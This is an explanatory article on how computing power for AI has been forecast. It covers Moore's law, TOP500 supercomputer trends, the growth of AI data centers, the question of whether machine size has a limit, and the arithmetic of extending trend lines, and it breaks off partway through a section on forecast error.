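# How computing power for AI has been forecast, and whether supercomputers have a size limit

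## What is forecast, and what "no known upper limit" means

Forecasts of computing power extend a past trend in computer hardware to a later date. Since the 1970s, researchers have used them to estimate when a machine will calculate as fast as a human brain, and so when hardware would suffice for human-level artificial intelligence (AI). More recently, they have used them to estimate how much computing will go into the largest AI models. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) started from the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 trillion operations per second. He assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months and calculated when supercomputers would reach his estimates of the brain's speed.

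Extending a trend is safe only if nothing stops the growth before the target date. Some forecasters respond that builders can always make a supercomputer more powerful by adding processors, because its size has no known upper limit. This claim also matters for comparing digital minds with human ones. In a 2012 paper on the advantages digital minds might have, Kaj Sotala pointed out that they can move to more powerful hardware, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. The size of that advantage depends on how powerful the hardware can become. But "computing power" can refer to at least five quantities, which have grown at different rates, and "no known upper limit" can mean three things, which require different evidence.

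### Units

Early writers on brain hardware counted in operations per second, or ops, without settling what one operation is. Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gives as 10¹⁷ ops. His comparison of brains with machines therefore counts both one bit crossing a synapse and one step of computer arithmetic as an operation.

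Later work mostly uses the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, used FLOP/s when it investigated how much computing would match the brain's abilities. A machine that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 100 days performs a total of about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

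Older figures convert only roughly to FLOP/s. In a 2008 report on whole brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom compared computers' ratings in MIPS (millions of instructions per second, another early measure) with their ratings in FLOP/s. The two rose together, but the ratio between them varied at least a hundredfold from machine to machine. But for a quantity that doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

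Each FLOP also has a precision, the number of bits the machine uses to hold a number. Scientific simulations generally need 64 bits, about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors add up over a long calculation. Training an AI model requires much less precision, so developers use 16 bits or fewer. A chip built for AI can do many more of these operations per second than 64-bit ones, so the same machine has different speeds at different precisions. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 fastest computers that submit a benchmark result, uses 64-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses 16-bit figures, so comparing the two requires a conversion.

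Another unit, used for AI chips, is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total as more than 15 million, needing over 10 gigawatts of electricity. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that one million H100-equivalents would let a company carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. The unit is useful for adding up different kinds of chips, but a total in H100-equivalents doesn't show whether the chips are in one building or a thousand.

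### Five quantities under one name

Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a processor, and the number per chip is the quantity with the longest record. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chips, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the number on logic chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s.

Computing per dollar is the speed a buyer gets for a fixed sum. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a growth rate for computing per dollar since 2010 and a separate, much higher rate for the training compute of notable AI models.

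The speed of the fastest single machine depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars somebody is willing to spend. What counts as a supercomputer also changes over time. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) calls the term relative to the state of computing at the time, and notes that US export officials had to raise the threshold in their own definition in 1994. Pilz and colleagues assembled data from 2019 to 2025 on over 500 AI data centers, which they call AI supercomputers.

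The last quantity is total installed computing, which counts all chips regardless of who owns them or what they run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025.

Some authors report growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. A doubling time of T months is a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a quantity that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, a year. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months.

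| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per logic chip | 1.41× | 24 months | 32× | IEEE Spectrum |
| Computing per dollar | 1.35× | about 28 months | 20× | *International AI Safety Report* |
| Fastest AI data center | 2.5× | 9 months | about 10,000× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Training compute of notable models | about 4× | 6 months | about 1,000,000× | *International AI Safety Report* |
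| All installed AI computing | 3× (2025 only) | about 7.6 months | about 60,000× | Epoch AI |

The rates come from different periods, and the last covers only one year, so the ten-year column simply compounds each rate and is not a prediction. Still, at these rates, mistaking growth in computing per dollar for growth in training compute leads to an error of a factor of about 50,000 after a decade.

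Changes in spending and training time help explain the gaps. According to Pilz and colleagues, the hardware cost of the leading AI data centers rose 1.9-fold a year while their speed rose 2.5-fold. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.35 in the table. The rest of the growth came from extra spending, which could stop for reasons unrelated to chips. Training compute is the machine's peak speed multiplied by the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieve, so it can grow faster than the machine's speed for a while if developers train for longer.

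A forecaster who sticks to one of these quantities must still choose which data to extend. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) to simulate a brain as a network of simplified neurons. They got 2042 by extending the price trend of ordinary computers and 2019 by extending that of supercomputers.

### What Moore's law covers

Much of the confusion goes back to Moore's law, which people cite for nearly all of the five. Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which examines how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components lowers that cost until defects spoil so many chips that it rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 components at the time. Moore observed that this number had roughly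 doubled every year and expected the same for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He came close. By Mack's account, the memory chips that Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing in 1975 had some 32,000 components.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever circuit and device design that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips had hardly any waste left to remove, and he estimated that such design could contribute another factor of four at most. Without further gains from design, he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end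 of the decade.

Both claims are about components on one chip. They leave out how fast the chip runs, how many chips a machine contains and how much anyone spends on it. For decades this mattered little, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Mack says this trend ended in the early 2000s, when transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. Much of the later gain in performance came from putting several processors on a chip. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) concludes that transistor density is no longer an accurate proxy for computing power.

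The widely quoted 18-month doubling time appears in neither of Moore's papers. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, it comes from David House of Intel, who was speaking of chip performance. People have since applied it to other things. *More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) criticizes a published chart of Intel processors whose caption gave a doubling time of 18 months, although the plotted line doubled every 26 months. Over ten years, the line implies about 25-fold growth and the caption about 100-fold.

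In a note to his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that it is unclear exactly what Moore's law says, since people disagree about the doubling time and the original statement was about density, not speed. He proposed using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a 2000 postscript, he supported this definition by pointing out that IBM's planned Blue Gene machine would get its speed more from massive parallelism (many processors working at once) than from faster processors. His version is more useful to a forecaster with a fixed budget, but it is a different law, and Moore's data do not directly support it.

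Mollick (2006) thinks the law has looked so accurate because of such revisions, in which people replaced one law with another as the industry changed but kept the name. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) goes further and treats the law as an idea that can change form but cannot end. That may be a fair description of the law's history, but it makes the law useless as a premise, because no observation could count against it.

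### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that a supercomputer has no known upper limit may mean any of these:

(a) Physics sets no bound on computing power.

(b) Nobody knows of a general ceiling, meaning a machine size beyond which adding processors would not increase useful output on any task.

(c) Growth can continue at its present rate.

Evidence on (a) has to come from physical theory, by deriving how much information a given amount of space, matter or energy can store or process. Bostrom thought it clear that Moore's law must eventually fail. He cited the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a given volume with a given energy can contain. This bound restricts density but still allows a bigger machine in a bigger volume. To rule out endless exponential growth, Bostrom also needed the premise that nobody can expand into space faster than light, so the volume within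 reach grows no faster than the cube of time. An argument against (a) may therefore limit density or the rate of growth without setting a maximum size.

The relevant evidence for (b) is how output changes as a machine gains processors. Because (b) says "no task at all", establishing a general ceiling would require a mechanism that stops every task from gaining. One task that still gains is enough to show that a machine of that size has not reached the ceiling. Results for single programs therefore do not establish a general ceiling. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a neural simulation on a Blue Gene computer whose speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096 but which showed a 23% overhead at 8,192. Végh (2020) cites earlier work in which, past a certain point, adding processors made a program take longer. Amdahl's law, which concerns the indivisible part of a job, explains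 many such cases. Code-breaking by exhaustive search is at the other extreme, since each processor can try its own keys, and Bostrom mentions a project of the time to spread easily divided work over the computers of a hundred thousand volunteers. For sizes that nobody has built, Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024) model a computer in the limit of a very large number of connected devices and derive how various scientific algorithms would perform on it.

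Whether machines have a size limit is a separate question from whether one particular use of them does. The objection that a hundred thousand separate jobs are not one machine doing one thing is fair for training one model, but it concerns only the second question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI: running more copies of a system does not make any single copy more intelligent, though the copies together might do the work of a large organization.

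Whether (c) holds depends on supplies of electricity, chips and money. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading AI data center of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry can probably find the chips and the money, but are less sure about the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they meet power and other limits. If they grow fourfold each year, that will take less than seven years. Reading (c) can be false even if (b) is true. If the performance of the fastest machine grew by 10% a year instead of 150%, extra processors would still be useful, but every forecast based on the old rate would give dates that are far too early.

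"No known upper limit" means that nobody has found a limit, and how much that tells us depends on how large the machines built so far are. Suppose engineers have built machines up to a certain size and each addition helped. This shows that there is no general limit below that size, but the engineers would have seen the same results if there were a limit at ten times that size. Showing that there is no limit at all requires an argument about machines that do not exist yet.

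In 1965 Moore saw no reason why the rate of growth should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, and it roughly did. In 1975 the curve still showed no slowdown, but Moore predicted one because he had separated the growth into its causes and found that one of them had nearly run out. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. He added that doubling might continue after that date, but that nobody could use the law to argue that it would.

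## How fast the largest machines have grown

Bostrom's doubts about Moore's law after 2012 were well timed. The speed of the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer nearly doubled every year until 2013, and since then it has taken more than two years to double. Most machines built for AI are not in that ranking, and they have grown faster than supercomputers did even before 2013. A forecaster therefore has to choose between two trends that measure different things.

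### The TOP500 since 1993

The longest record is the TOP500 list. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the list began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. The organizers compiled a second list later in 1993, found the comparison valuable, and have published a new one every June and November since. Owners enter a machine by submitting its speed on HPL, a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The figures are therefore measurements, not manufacturers' claims, but they cover only one kind of calculation and only the machines whose owners take part.

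Speeds on this scale usually come with prefixes. A teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, a petaflop/s 10¹⁵, an exaflop/s 10¹⁸ and a zettaflop/s 10²¹.

| List | Fastest machine | Its speed (FLOP/s) | Sum of all 500 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 (US) | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner (US) | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | 1.17 × 10¹⁶ |
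| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 3.39 × 10¹⁶ | 2.23 × 10¹⁷ |
| June 2018 | Summit (US) | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | 1.22 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2020 | Fugaku (Japan) | 4.42 × 10¹⁷ | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 1.10 × 10¹⁸ | 4.40 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2025 | El Capitan (US) | 1.81 × 10¹⁸ | 1.50 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 1.87 × 10¹⁹ |
| November 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 1.96 × 10¹⁹ |

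From June 1993 to June 2013, the sum grew 1.84-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. From then to November 2026 it grew 1.40-fold a year, doubling every 25 months. Over ten years, the early rate gives about 440-fold growth and the later one about 28-fold. Growth in the speed of the fastest machine slowed from 1.94-fold a year to 1.37-fold. These rates depend more on the choice of dates than the sum's do, because the top speed rises in jumps and the jump to Tianhe-2 was unusually large.

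The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown earlier, to 2008, when owners also began to replace their machines less often. But the list's total performance still grew 1.8-fold a year between 2008 and 2013. Perhaps the slowdown began among the smaller machines, which make up most of the list but contribute little to its total. By July 2015 it was clear across the list, and The Next Platform (2015) reported that growth from list to list had been at an all-time low for two years.

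*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a much lower figure for the long-run trend, citing Benhari and colleagues (2024) for growth of 1.45-fold a year in the top machine's speed between 1994 and 2023. Over 29 years, that rate would multiply speed by about 48,000. In the 29 years from June 1993 to June 2022, the top machine's speed rose about 18 million-fold, or 1.78-fold a year. A rate of 1.45 is close to the growth since 2013, but it is too low for the whole period. Using it makes the historical gap between supercomputers and AI machines look wider than it was.

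The sum grew 31% between November 2025 and November 2026, which is below the average since 2013, but not dramatically. Figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) show that it rose 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, with nearly three fifths of the increase coming from LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen. The November 2026 list, taken alone, looks like a further slowdown. The sum rose just 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). TOP500 (2026) reported that the ten leading machines had not changed since June and that only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever by a wide margin.

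There was a similar lull in 2020. That November, TOP500 (2020) reported that the curve was flattening: the sum had grown 9% in six months, and the list had the fewest new entries up to that time. Over the next 19 months, the sum grew about 1.45-fold a year. One weak half-year is therefore poor evidence of a new trend, though the record low in new machines still needs explaining.

### Why the list slowed

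The common explanation for the slowdown in the early 2010s is that each new generation of chips brought smaller gains. The Next Platform blames the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. That pattern broke down in the mid-2000s.

The power figures of three leading machines suggest a slightly different account. Roadrunner drew 2.3 megawatts in 2008, Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 in 2013 and LineShine draws 42.2. Between Roadrunner and Tianhe-2, speed per watt rose about 1.34-fold a year and power about 1.5-fold. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine, speed per watt rose about 1.28-fold a year and power only 1.07-fold. Gains in speed per watt therefore slowed a little, while growth in the machines' size, measured by power, slowed sharply. After Dennard scaling ended, builders apparently kept speed growing at the old pace for some years by making machines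 that used far more power. Three machines are thin evidence, but this account fits Pilz and colleagues' observation that government-funded projects have historically shaped the list and that their budgets rose only slowly.

More recently, efficiency gains have slowed too. The most efficient machine on the list achieved 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, an increase of 31% a year. In June 2026 the record was 73 billion, an increase of about 4% a year since 2023. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and uses twice the power.

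This stall may partly reflect what the benchmark measures. TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that does much of its work at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, ran 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. The ratio was 7.9 for JUPITER Booster in Germany, which uses Nvidia's older GH200 chips. Chip designers seem to have put much of their recent effort into the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs, which adds little to HPL scores.

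The usual explanation for the lack of new machines in 2026 is the AI boom. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the low turnover to shortages, since the largest cloud companies are buying up memory and other components. It also reports the TOP500 organizers' view that technical progress has not slowed. The organizers cite an estimate that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The timing fits, and such shortages would delay a university's purchase more than a cloud company's. However, none of these accounts includes a count of delayed orders or cancelled projects. The AI boom also can't explain the bend of 2013, which came about a decade before it. The efficiency figures suggest that 64-bit computing would have slowed somewhat even with plentiful chips.

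Some of the missing growth is in machines that were not submitted to the list. TechSpot (2026) reports that Chinese institutions have been largely absent since 2023, when Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems as relations with the United States worsened. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) mentioned that China was known to have several exaflop/s-class machines that it did not enter. Clusters at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois are also missing, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). These absences lower the list's total, and LineShine's arrival shows how much one submission can change it. They probably had little to do with the original bend, because Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017.

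AI data centers are the largest group of machines missing from the list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten owned by a big cloud company. A company that needs its chips for training models has little reason to use them for a 64-bit benchmark.

### Petascale, exascale and zettascale

Supercomputer builders set their goals in steps of a thousand, which makes their forecasts easy to check. In February 1994, when the fastest machine ran at less than 0.2 teraflop/s, specialists met in Pasadena to work out what a petaflop/s machine would require. *Enabling Technologies for Petaflops Computing* (Sterling, Messina and Smith, 1995) reports their conclusion that such a machine would be feasible in about 20 years if semiconductors improved as the industry projected. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached a petaflop/s in 2008, about six years earlier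 than forecast.

Extending the trend from the first four years of the TOP500 would have given a more accurate forecast. The fastest machine's speed doubled every 11 or 12 months between June 1993 and June 1997, when ASCI Red reached 1.07 teraflop/s. At that rate, the first petaflop/s machine would have arrived at the end of 2006.

Both methods gave dates that were too early for the next step. Peter Kogge and colleagues (2008) wrote the *ExaScale Computing Study* for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted to know whether an exaflop/s machine was possible by 2015. The study's target of 20 megawatts required 50 billion FLOP/s per watt, more than a hundred times what Roadrunner achieved. Even an aggressive design with specially developed chips would have needed about 67 megawatts. Kogge and colleagues considered energy the most serious of four main obstacles. The others were memory,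 the huge number of operations that had to run in parallel, and hardware failures.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed an exaflop/s on the June 2022 list, seven years after the study's target date. It used 21 megawatts for 1.1 exaflop/s, almost exactly meeting a power target that the study's own design had missed by a factor of three. Extrapolating the top machine's growth from 1993 to 2008 would have predicted early 2019, about three years too soon. A Chinese machine may have come first. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) calls Frontier the first US system to exceed an exaflop/s, which does not rule out earlier machines that China never submitted.

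Published dates for the first zettaflop/s machine vary widely. In 2021, Intel executives spoke of reaching zettascale by 2027. In 2018, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology suggested 2035, with a power budget of 100 megawatts. In 2023, Lisa Su, the head of AMD, also put the date at around 2035 but expected such a machine to need around 500 megawatts.

If the speed of the TOP500 leader keeps growing 1.37-fold a year, it will reach a zettaflop/s on HPL in about 2046. It would get there around 2035 only if growth returned to its pre-2013 rate. Power is the harder problem, because at the best efficiency on the June 2026 list, a zettaflop/s machine would draw nearly 14 gigawatts. Running it on 500 megawatts would require a 27-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take about 12 years at the pace of 2013 to 2023 and several times longer at the pace since then.

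### AI machines from 2019 to 2025

Nobody runs an official ranking of AI machines, so Pilz and colleagues assembled their own. They searched Google, collected company announcements, picked out TOP500 entries with many AI chips, and went through Epoch AI's database of notable models to find the hardware behind them. They included a system if it was on one campus, had chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance at the time. To measure how fast the largest machines grew, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

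Performance in this dataset is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's advertised peak speed per chip. Where owners had not disclosed a machine's power or cost, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the type and number of chips. The table combines their results with two series from Epoch AI, which follow the record for a single site.

| What grew | Growth per year | Range | Doubling time | Period and source |
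|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months | 2019–2025, Pilz and colleagues |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 | 18 months | same |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 | 18 months | same |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2 | 12 months | same |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 | 13 months | same |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 | 28 months | same |
| Record site, capacity at 8 bits | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1 | 7 months | 2024–2026, Epoch AI |
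| Record site, IT power | 2.3× | 1.9–2.7 | 10 months | 2024–2026, Epoch AI |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in performance, each by a factor of 1.6, for a total of about 2.5. The 1.6-fold gain per chip is higher than the 1.38-fold gain for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision, probably because the largest machines use the newest chips. Nvidia's V100 made up over 90% of the installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had overtaken it by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

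Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The trend uses only the top ten machines, so gaps among smaller ones don't affect it, but missing a few of the largest could shift it.

The measured growth rate also depends on the starting year. Several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether their data for those years are incomplete. One of them was Summit, the leading AI machine of 2019, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. That is growth of about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold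 trend for the top ten, because Summit began far ahead of the rest. Chip numbers had not been rising steadily before 2019 either, since Tianhe-2 already had 48,000 accelerator chips in 2013. A forecast that uses 2.5-fold growth therefore extends a pattern of the 2020s rather than a long-standing trend.

### Records at single sites

Epoch AI has continued the data series with newer figures. It estimates the size of data centers from building permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. In June 2026, it reported that the largest computing capacity at a single site had grown from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months.

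The data don't establish that growth has accelerated from the nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues found. Epoch AI fitted its line to ten records set in less than two years. When it varied the dates and sizes at random within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes the 2.5-fold rate equivalent to doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's series also counts 8-bit arithmetic and follows only the record holder, while Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit figures and the top ten.

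The record for power draw has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more computing per watt. In September, Epoch AI put the record at 237 megawatts in August 2024 and 946 megawatts in June 2026, with a doubling time of ten months. These figures are for IT power, which covers the computers and network but not cooling.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site with the most IT power in November 2026 is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. It has an estimated 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third at 824. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true order could differ.

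Colossus 2 is the largest data center by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). It also gets more computing from each watt than New Carlisle. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle in March were 690,000 H100-equivalents at 910 megawatts, and it projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in July at nearly the same power. Neither site necessarily works as one machine for training a model, because an owner can divide a data center among many jobs, and a few owners have linked several campuses for one job.

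In June, Epoch AI expected growth to pause because it had found no site that would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the record were still 1.1 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, it would be little more than a quarter of the fitted line's value of about 4 million. Epoch AI expected growth to catch up quickly after that, with 3.5 million at a site in Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Both figures are still somewhat below the line.

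The September data make the pause look shorter, because they show Colossus 2 expanding to 1,531 megawatts in February 2027, which would raise the record well before the new sites open. But each of the three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 has only about half the power that the trend predicts. If construction goes as planned, the doubling time for power would lengthen from 10 months to about 20. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend is based on six past records and builders may still change their plans. Its nearest-term projection, that New Carlisle would reach 1,037 megawatts in October, matches the site's size in the November ranking.

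### Why the two lines diverged

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why AI machines grew faster than the TOP500. AI chips improved faster than general-purpose processors, since designers could optimize them for multiplying matrices in parallel. Investment in AI machines also rose much faster.

The power figures suggest that the leading AI machines grew faster mostly because of investment. Their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, almost the same as the 1.31-fold that Pilz and colleagues cite for the most efficient machines on the TOP500 between 2013 and 2023. But their power doubled every year, while that of the TOP500's leader has grown about 7% a year since 2013. That is enough to explain nearly the whole gap between 2.5-fold and 1.37-fold growth. Specialized chips also brought a large gain in speed, but much of it came before the AI series begins. Summit's V100 chips already had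 dedicated units for low-precision matrix arithmetic.

Companies paid for most of this growth. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Summit's hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Colossus's about $7 billion. Once AI models began to earn money, a larger machine could attract more users and investment, which a government research machine does not do in the same way. As a result, New Carlisle now has about 25 times the power of LineShine. Whether companies can keep finding the electricity and the money is a separate question.

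### Why the two lines need separate charts

Plotting the two series together would be badly misleading, even though both are in FLOP/s. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, appears in both. Its speed is 1.8 exaflop/s on HPL and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which uses mixed precision. Pilz and colleagues, who count the advertised 16-bit peak, put El Capitan at 22% of Colossus, or about 44 exaflop/s.

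Colossus has a 16-bit peak of about 200 exaflop/s. On a shared chart it would appear 110 times as fast as El Capitan, but in a like-for-like comparison it is less than five times as fast.

No fixed factor can convert HPL speeds into mixed-precision speeds. LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, ran 3.6 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP as on HPL, while El Capitan ran about nine times as fast and CHIE-4 more than 24 times. LineShine ranks first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP, and CHIE-4 moves from 21st to seventh. A theoretical peak speed also assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time, which no real program achieves.

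The same problem occurs within AI. During the years Pilz and colleagues studied, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and partly on to 8-bit. When the researchers count each machine at its fastest precision, their estimate of growth for company machines rises from 2.7-fold to 3.0-fold a year, partly because the unit changes.

Whether the zettascale forecasts have been met depends on how speed is measured. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1.98 petaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so New Carlisle's 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 amounted to about 1.4 zettaflop/s. By that count, the first zettascale site is already running, although the fastest machine in the world as measured by HPL reaches only 0.2% of a zettaflop/s.

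## How a trend line becomes a forecast, and how its error grows

After deciding which machines to count and at what precision, a forecaster takes the logarithms of past values, fits a straight line to them and extends the line until it crosses a target. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line because a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year adds the same amount to its logarithm every year.

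### From a series to a date

If C₀ is the computing power at the start and T is the doubling time, the computing power after a time t is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = T × log₂(target/C₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and T is the time each one takes. In March 2025, a machine 100 times as fast as Colossus, then the leader, was 6.6 doublings away. At nine months per doubling, that takes 60 months, so the trend line reaches that speed in March 2030.

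An error in the target shifts the date by the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the error, however distant the target is. A thousandfold error amounts to about ten doublings, which moves the date by about 15 years if the doubling time is 18 months, and by less than six years if it is seven months. This is why people could publish dates for brain-scale hardware while disagreeing enormously about the brain's speed. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If Colossus's successors double in speed every 12 months instead of every nine, a machine 100 times as fast as Colossus arrives after 80 months instead of 60, and the delay is twice as long for a target twice as many doublings away.

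When a quantity grows faster, the forecast date for reaching a target depends less on the exact target, but an error in the date causes a larger error in the level. If the quantity doubles every 18 months, a one-year error in the date makes the level wrong by a factor of 1.6. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is 3.3.

### Splitting the trend into factors

A single line hides what drives the growth. Finer forecasts of training compute therefore start from an identity:

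training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × running time

A 100-day training run on all 200,000 chips of Colossus would total about 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the peak on average.

Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. The speed of company machines at their fastest precision rose 3.0-fold a year, and Pilz and colleagues cite 1.4-fold yearly growth in the running time of the largest training runs. Together these give 4.2-fold growth a year, which matches the growth in training compute that Sevilla and Roldán measured for the largest models between 2018 and 2024, so the share of peak speed need not have changed.

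Splitting the trend into factors is useful because some of them have obvious limits. A developer who now achieves 40% of peak performance can improve that by at most a factor of 2.5. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if running times kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest runs of 2030 might last 16 months, which is longer than optimal. If running times stop growing, training compute can keep to its past trend only if the machines grow faster. In 1975, Moore used the same kind of reasoning to predict a slowdown.

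The other common version follows the money:

training compute = spending × computing per dollar

This identity can be applied to machines, with hardware cost as the spending, to show how much a forecast depends on budgets. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of June 2030 will be 100 times as fast as Colossus and that its hardware will cost $200 billion, about 29 times Colossus's $7 billion. Speed per dollar then has to improve only 3.5-fold in five years. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the projected doublings in speed.

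### How fast the error grows

How far off a trend forecast is likely to be depends on what happens after an unusual year. An ordinary regression treats each departure from the line as temporary. If transistors are unusually cheap this year, it predicts that next year's price will be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that the surprise is permanent and that progress continues from the new level:

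yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift μ. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, she adds τ times that average to the latest value of y.

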